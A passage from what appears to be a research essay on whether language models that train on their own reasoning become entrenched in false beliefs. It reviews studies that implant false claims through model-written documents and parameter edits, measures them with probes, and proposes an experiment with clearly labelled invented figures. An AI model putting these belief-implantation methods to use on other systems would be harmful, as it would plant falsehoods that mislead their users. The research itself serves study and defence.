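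Psychologists think people treat ease of recall as a sign of truth. Models' own text is easier for them to predict. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that each of five models was more certain of the next token in its own text than in text from the others. In a comparison of model sizes, this difference was essentially absent at about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion.

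Ordinary training does not turn ease of prediction into belief. If anything, a token that already has a high probability under the model produces a smaller update. But when developers reward certainty, they do use ease of prediction as a sign of quality. In that case the parallel with human memory has a mechanism behind it, though only because developers chose that reward.

### Whether the source is remembered

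People can come to remember their own guesses as things they saw. If models are similar, a model trained on its own guesses should become unable to identify their source. There is good reason to expect this, since ordinary training adjusts the weights by the same rule whether a sentence came from an encyclopedia or from the model. When STaR uses a hint to lead the model to an answer, it removes the hint before training the model on the reasoning.

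However, training can leave traces of roughly when a model learned a fact. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on six sets of facts in sequence. A simple classifier using the model's internal states could tell whether a name came from the first or last set with about 90% accuracy. After 30 more passes over all the sets mixed together, its accuracy fell to about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. These traces do not show who wrote the information. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) describes training a model to name the document behind an answer by giving each training document an identifier. Developers may therefore be able to train models to remember their sources.

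Evidence about whether models recognise their own writing is mixed. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), models asked which of ten systems had written a passage did little better than chance. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites other experiments in which some models clearly did better than chance.

Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, asked six models whether they or the user had supplied a word. The models always identified their own words when asked immediately. When asked after a list of word pairs, they correctly identified 38% of their own words and 76% of the user's. People make a similar error when they mistake something they imagined for something they perceived. But most of the models could barely tell the two kinds of word apart and tended to answer that the user had supplied the word, so the result may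 reflect a default answer more than a confused memory.

Within a prompt, repetition can also outweigh a source's credibility. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found in *Whose Facts Win?* that 13 models preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media, but that repeating the less credible source's information could reverse the preference. This resembles the finding that students were as influenced by one witness interviewed three times as by three separate witnesses.

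### Whether feedback arrives

The comparison holds best for the effects of feedback. It predicts that an error repeated without outside correction will persist, that false confirmation will strengthen it, and that the right answer will usually correct it. The mathematics of training predicts roughly the same effects for unselected samples, wrong majority votes and gold labels, respectively.

Being told only that an answer is wrong doesn't help people or models much. A person may then look up the right answer, but a model trained on rewards has to find it by chance.

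Leaving out a falsehood is also different from correcting it. When Tian and Rizoiu gave models more training without the false statements about capitals, the number of answers that began with the false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. In another experiment, models that had trained on false statements were then trained on true ones. They preferred the true capital in at least 96% of direct comparisons but picked the right card in only 10.8% of games, slightly below chance. Copies trained on the same true statements, but never on the false ones, picked the right card in 88.4% of games.

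This resembles the continued influence effect in people but seems to have a different cause. In total, 696 games went wrong even though the model preferred the true capital on every direct question. At most 25 of those games ended with the false capital. The models answered "true" about half the time whatever the right answer was, so they seem to have lost the ability to answer this type of question. Corrected models still got 82.7% of games right when their original training had included true statements alongside the false ones.

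### What competes with the error

Some theories of human memory propose that a falsehood competes with its correction. If the same happens in a model, training on the truth will hide a false answer without erasing it. This has some support. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught a small Qwen model twenty invented facts, one after another. By the end, the model sometimes could not answer any question about an earlier fact. But in the runs that used repeated statements, such facts had kept a median of 69% of the log probability they had gained from training.

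*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) describes models that lost access to old facts while learning new ones, then recovered them without seeing them again. According to the paper, training shifted the model's representations of the old facts together, and normalization within the network later undid the shift. A hidden falsehood might return in the same way. This would look like a person relapsing into a corrected belief, but the cause would be a shift in the model's representations rather than a forgotten correction.

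O'Neill and colleagues also found that facts survived better when later facts were worded in varied ways, while how the original fact was worded made no clear difference. This counts against the idea that a false answer will last longer simply because a self-training loop repeats it in many pieces of reasoning.

True statements compete with false ones during training as well. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) trained Qwen models on statements about 52 facts. When 10% of the statements were false, models preferred the false answer in 5% to 9% of cases. This rose to between 27% and 33% when half the statements were false, and to over 55% when at least 90% were. A training loop that rewards the majority answer could resemble the last condition when the majority is wrong, because every rewarded answer to that question is false. Churina and colleagues mention the illusory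 truth effect, but as "motivation, not equivalence".

### Uses and limits of the comparison

The comparison is useful because it leads to testable predictions. People held on more firmly to a false relationship after explaining why it might be true, so a model might be harder to correct after training on an argument for a false answer than after training on the answer alone. People's confident errors sometimes returned within a week of correction, which suggests testing a corrected model again after further training. Both experiments would be worth running even if models and people have nothing in common internally.

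The main objection to the comparison is that developers can control a model's history in ways that no one can control a person's. They can restore its old weights if someone has kept a copy, so a false belief need not be permanent. STaR starts each round of training from the original model, so an error passes between rounds only through the training text, whereas each time a person recalls something, they start from the memory as the last recollection left it. Developers can also train a model on answers sampled exactly according to its own probabilities, but a person cannot rehearse a memory in exact proportion to their uncertainty.

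Because a model can be copied, researchers can also test what the comparison with human memory only suggests. Tian and Rizoiu trained one copy of a model on false capitals and another on true ones. They trained a third copy on the true capitals with a different random seed, to see how much two copies trained on true capitals would differ anyway. Psychologists have to compare different people because they cannot find out how the same witness would have answered without the rehearsal.

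## How could entrenchment be measured?

Researchers could train one copy of a model on its own reasoning for a false answer and another copy on something else, then compare how much evidence each needs before it drops the error. Most of the tools already exist, including ways to implant a false belief, test how deeply a model holds it, and detect whether the model's reasoning drifts towards its first opinion. The main difficulty is that a model needs more correction to drop an error it considers more probable, even if the error isn't entrenched.

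### Testing how deeply a model holds a belief

Implanted false beliefs are useful for measuring entrenchment because researchers know both the truth and the source of the error. Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims of varying plausibility in Llama 3.3 70B. Some were conceivable reports of recent events, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to LIV Golf in 2022. Others were subtle technical errors, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. Egregious claims, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, contradicted basic knowledge.

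They implanted each claim in three ways: with a persuasive prompt, with a direct edit to the model's parameters, and by training on 40,000 model-written documents that treated the claim as true. They then tested what they call belief depth, which has three parts:

- **Use in related tasks.** Besides writing code for an oven, a model might have to describe safety rules for a commercial bakery or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depend on the baking temperature only indirectly.
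- **Robustness.** The researchers told the model that it had just trained on something false, asked it to find the error in a text, and had a second model argue against the claim for four turns.
- **Internal representations.** A probe, which is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, judged whether the model represented the claim like a true statement or a false one.

Prompted models used the false claims in related tasks but often abandoned them when challenged. The effects of parameter edits rarely spread beyond the edited statement. Document training worked best, and models trained this way often defended the claims when challenged, citing details from the invented documents. The method was much less reliable for blatantly false claims. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticise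 a text. On most tests, the probability that the original model assigned to a false claim explained about 60% of the variation in how well document training implanted it.

Standard probes classified most of the claims implanted by documents as true. A stricter test implanted 20 false and 20 true claims together in Llama 3.1 8B and trained probes specifically to tell them apart. These probes identified most of the false claims and missed only the most plausible ones. However, the false documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, and the probes may have detected those words, so the result does not prove that the model disbelieved the claims they identified as false.

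Two other results from Slocum and colleagues bear on self-training. When a model reasoned for longer about an implanted claim, it changed its position in at most 10% of cases, even when told to look for contradictions. With the number of documents fixed, using more distinct prompts to write them made little difference to the model's answers to direct questions but greatly increased its use of the claim in related tasks. Self-generated reasoning can reach the same false answer in many ways, so training on it might produce a deeper belief than training on the answer alone, even if both make the answer equally probable.

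One weakness of these tests is that they discard ambiguous responses. If training makes a model vaguer, the rate of false belief can stay high even though it is based on fewer responses. Comparisons between models should therefore include every response in the total.

### When measures of belief disagree

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that document training sometimes fails to implant a belief, so researchers have to check each claim separately, with the same methods they would use on a belief the model already had.

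Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to avoid training a new model for every claim. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, putting the relevant fact in a tag before each document, so that the model would later believe any new fact in the tag. On simple questions, the original model acted on a new false fact without citing the prompt 9% of the time. This rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. But these beliefs were less robust to pushback from a user than beliefs implanted by training on documents about a single fact. A 27-billion-parameter model never acted on the new fact without citing the prompt more than 20% of the time, so most of its apparent belief was the model following the tag.

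Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the smaller model for acting on the fact without mentioning the tag. This raised the measured belief rate, but as they point out, the reward was close to the measure itself, so the model may just have learned to stop mentioning the tag. They also looked for words such as "false" and "wrong" in the model's activations, using a method that translates activations into words. Such words were common when the original model processed a false fact and rare in the trained models. This is some evidence of a real change in belief, since the reward did not act on activations directly.

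Measures can also conflict after training on wrong answers. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, found that a model trained this way gave wrong answers to new questions but still assigned higher probabilities to the true answers in multiple-choice tests. They defined a model's surviving belief in a true fact as

(average probe score of true statements − average probe score of false statements) / *s*,

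where *s* is the standard deviation of the scores on unrelated prompts. Training on a coherent account of a world in which the false fact was true usually made this figure negative, meaning that the probe favoured the false version. Training on the same fact as a bare instruction to assert it left more belief in the truth. It also produced more harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to unrelated questions for 11 of the 12 facts.

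Recording only which answer a model prefers can miss a large change. Tian and Rizoiu's smallest model still got some capitals right after training on false ones. For those, the true capital's average lead over the false one had shrunk from 18.4 to 0.15 natural-log units per token, so the model was close to preferring the false one.

### Does reasoning drift towards the first opinion?

A model could also resist correction by reasoning its way back to what it first thought. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, test for this using a property of rational belief. Someone who expects to be more confident tomorrow should already be more confident today, so the direction of a rational change of mind should be unpredictable. Across many questions, they fit the line

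change in belief = β₀ + *M* × first belief + error.

The slope, *M*, is the Martingale Score. It should be zero for a rational reasoner, and a positive score means that opinions tend to move further in the direction they already lean. If *M* is 0.1, a belief that starts at 80% will on average gain six percentage points relative to one that starts at 20%.

They applied this to six models reasoning about forecasts, contested opinions and whether a conference should accept a paper. GPT-4o rated how strongly each reasoning step supported the claim. With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, subject and prompt had a positive score. The average score was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. Higher scores were associated with less accurate forecasts, but not with less accurate judgements about papers.

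The score may not be very sensitive. Instructing the models to stick to their first opinion raised it only from 0.075 to 0.082 on average, and all three negative scores occurred under that instruction. Beliefs close to 0 or 1 have little room to move further, which might explain part of this.

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, identify another problem. If a judge happens to rate the first belief too high, the next rating will probably be lower, even if the model's view has not changed. For a rational model with independent rating errors, the expected slope is

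−σ² / (τ² + σ²),

where σ² is the variance of the errors and τ² is the variance of the true first beliefs. If errors make up a tenth of the total variance, the slope is −0.1, which is large enough to hide the drift reported for contested opinions. This bias cannot explain the positive scores, and may mean that they are too low.

After correcting for it, Akke and colleagues found negative scores when five leading models chose chemical and biological experiments, which means the models overreacted to new results. This is compatible with the finding by He, Shirado and colleagues because they studied how models reason with what they already have, while these models received new data in every round. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) measures drift directly from a model's probabilities, without a judge, and reports that training can sharply reduce it.

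The Martingale Score could show whether self-training makes a model's reasoning more self-confirming, but it does not measure how much evidence the model needs to correct a known error. If a rational model is 90% sure of a false date and is shown accurate records, its confidence in that date should predictably fall, so the expected change in its confidence is not zero.

### Why the probabilities have to match

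Earlier, each corrective note about the Harrow Bridge divided the odds of the false date by a constant *k*. In practice, the effect of each further example tends to shrink. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) models the effect of *N* examples on the log odds as proportional to *N*^(1−α), where α is between 0 and 1. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) uses the same kind of model to calculate the tipping point. If *L* is the log odds of the false answer and γ is the strength of the evidence, the number of examples needed to reach even odds is

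*N** = (*L*/γ)^(1/(1−α)).

Suppose α is 0.5 and self-training raises the odds of a false answer from 2 to 1 to 8 to 1. The log odds triple, so the model needs nine times as many examples, although it responds to evidence exactly as it did before. A researcher who compared the model only with its version before self-training could easily mistake the increase for a new resistance to evidence.

One way to reduce this problem is to measure how far the log odds move from each model's own starting point, as *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) does. But the effect of a note may depend on how many came before it, and a model that moves further is not necessarily better. The most responsive model in that paper made the least accurate forecasts. A more direct solution is to bring a control model to the same odds by other means and give both models the same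 evidence.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, show why this comparison could be informative. Someone who has seen one head in two coin tosses and someone who has seen 20 in 40 should both give the next toss a 50% chance of heads, but another head should change the first person's estimate much more. They call the number of new observations that a belief is worth its weight. To estimate it, they vary the proportion of heads in the old evidence and in *m* new tosses. If the model's final estimate changes with the old proportion at a rate *a* and with the new one at a rate *S*, the weight is

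*w* = *m* × *a*/*S*.

With 16 new tosses, *a* = 0.75 and *S* = 0.25, the old belief is worth 48 tosses.

Li and colleagues gave models 64 coin tosses, either as a full list or as a count of heads and tails, and picked cases where the two forms led to nearly the same estimate. In five of six models, the same 16 new tosses then moved one estimate 1.6 to 2.5 times as far as the other. The estimate based on the list moved less in four of those models, and the estimate based on the count moved less in one. As with the beliefs that Dies and colleagues compared, estimates with the same probability could differ in how firmly the model held them. However, the models received all the tosses in prompts, not through training. Li and colleagues suggest comparing two models fine-tuned in different ways to make the same prediction, which is essentially the control that research on self-training needs.

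### A complete experiment

The experiment could start with 60 natural false beliefs and 60 implanted ones, all of which can be checked against an external source. The rounding error in Python is a good natural example, because running the code shows the correct answer and testing similar cases can show whether a correction only teaches a different wrong rule. The implanted claims should be plausible, since very implausible ones are often fragile from the start. Slocum and colleagues paid roughly $80 per claim for most of their documents, so 60 claims would cost about $4,800 at that rate.

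Most implanted beliefs took hold after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, so researchers could adjust the number of documents until each false answer was about twice as likely as the true one. They would also need to implant some true claims, because document training could itself change how a model treats corrections. Sutradhar and Roger found that training on documents about a single false fact made models worse at distinguishing real things from fictional ones.

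Copies of the same starting model would then train for an equal number of steps on different texts.

| Training text | Purpose |
|---|---|
| The model's own reasoning for the false answer | Measures the effect of self-generated reasoning |
| The false answer alone | Shows what happens without an argument |
| Another model's reasoning for the same false answer | Shows whether it matters who wrote the argument |
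| Neutral text | Shows the effect of further training in general |

In each round, the first copy would write 32 responses to every question and train on those that reach the false answer, as it would after a wrong majority vote. The other model should hold the same false belief, because an argument written on request may differ from one written when answering normally. Neutral text could pad the answers to the length of the reasoning. Every comparison would need several random seeds.

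After each round, the researchers would record:

- the odds of the false answer against the true one, using wordings that did not appear in training, both with and without written reasoning;
- the confidence temperature and AUROC on several hundred separate questions, using the starting model's temperature as Sumit and colleagues did;
- how often the model uses the false belief in related tasks, with ambiguous responses kept in the total.

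As matched controls, they would also continue training the copies that learned from answers alone or from another model's reasoning, saving them frequently, until their false answers were as probable as the self-trained copy's. Reaching the same odds may take a different number of steps, so they should plot the correction needed against the starting odds for all the saved versions. If self-training makes a model less responsive to evidence, the self-trained copy's curve will lie above the others.

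### Measuring the correction

Evidence in a prompt and corrective training need separate tests. To test evidence in a prompt, the researchers would add notes one at a time, each with independent evidence for the truth, until the model gave the true answer as often as the false one. For the Harrow Bridge, a note might quote a 1932 newspaper that mentions the bridge's first anniversary.

Some prompts should instead contain equally detailed notes supporting a third, incorrect date. If a model accepts that date just as readily, it is copying the prompt, and we can infer little about how it weighs evidence from its accepting the right date. The final question must also stay the same for every copy. Li and colleagues found that one model never revised a stated probability under one wording, but gave it the weight of 54 observations under another.

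For the second test, the researchers would train each copy on the right answers and count the examples it needs before it gives the right answer more often than the false one. Supplying the right answer is better here than rewarding it, since rewards alone would make a copy that rarely gives the right answer seem harder to correct.

Researchers would then train the corrected copies on neutral text to see how much of the error returns. They would also need to train the original model on the same text for comparison. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, which tested models from Google's Gemma family, further training on harmless data also made the original model worse. After subtracting that change, none of the relapses was clearly different from zero. Without the subtraction, the training seemed to undo between 19% and 45% of the improvement.

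The related tasks should be repeated as well, since a correction can restore the answer but not its use. Tian and Rizoiu give a formula for separating this damage from the effect of extra training. If *G* is accuracy on the related task, they calculate

(*G* after correction − *G* after neutral training), for the model with false beliefs,

minus the same difference for a model that trained on the truth. In their three runs, the result was −67, −27 and −72 percentage points, so correction did far more damage to the models that had previously learned falsehoods.

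### An example with invented numbers

Suppose the experiment gave the following averages. The figures are invented, and for simplicity each note has the same effect on the odds.

| Training text | Odds of the false answer | Notes needed to reach even odds | Each note divides the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral text | 2 to 1 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Answers alone, trained to matching odds | 8 to 1 | 3 | 2.0 |
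| Another model's reasoning, trained to matching odds | 8 to 1 | 4.5 | 1.6 |
| The model's own reasoning | 8 to 1 | 6 | 1.4 |

The self-trained copy needs five more notes than the copy trained on neutral text. The copy trained on answers alone also needs two extra notes, so those two come from the higher odds. Training on the other model's reasoning adds another 1.5, which seem to come from learning an argument. Only the remaining 1.5 depend on the model having written the argument itself.

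Now suppose corrective training reduces the false answer from 89% of samples to 10% in both the self-trained copy and the copy trained on answers alone. Further neutral training then raises it to 34% in the self-trained copy and 22% in the answer-only copy. The same neutral training raises it by 6 points in the original model. The adjusted relapse is then (34 − 10 − 6)/(89 − 10), or 23%, for the self-trained copy and (22 − 10 − 6)/(89 − 10), or 8%, for the answer-only copy.

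### What would support or refute each claim

| Claim about self-training | Supporting result | Opposing result |
|---|---|---|
| It makes the false answer more probable | The odds rise more than with neutral text, including in new wordings | The odds rise no more than with neutral text |
| It makes the model overconfident | Confidence rises above accuracy on the separate questions | Confidence stays close to accuracy |
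| It makes the false belief harder to correct | At equal odds, the self-trained copy needs more notes or gold labels, or relapses more | At equal odds, all copies need about the same correction and relapse about equally |

The first claim would almost certainly hold on the exact questions used in training, since every selected response ends in the false answer. New wordings of those questions and related tasks would be a fairer test. To measure how often a training loop entrenches false answers when the researchers don't select for them, they could also train a copy of the model on whichever answer wins a majority vote among its own responses.

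If the model became overconfident, refitting the temperature and checking the AUROC would show whether only its overall confidence had changed or whether its confidence had also become worse at separating correct answers from incorrect ones.

For the third claim, the comparison with another model's reasoning matters most. If training on either model's reasoning made the belief equally hard to correct, the cause would be learning an argument for the false answer, whichever model wrote it. If a self-trained model resisted notes in a prompt but changed its answer after a few gold labels, its developers could fix the error fairly easily but its users could not.

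Finding no difference would refute the third claim only if the experiment was precise enough. Suppose the difference in ln *k* between two matched copies has a standard deviation of 0.3 across beliefs. With 120 independent beliefs, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 0.05 on either side of the average. A note that halves the odds has an effect of ln 2, and 0.05 is about 8% of that, so the experiment could rule out all but a small loss of responsiveness. With ten beliefs, the interval would extend about 0.2 on either side, and a loss of a quarter could go unnoticed.
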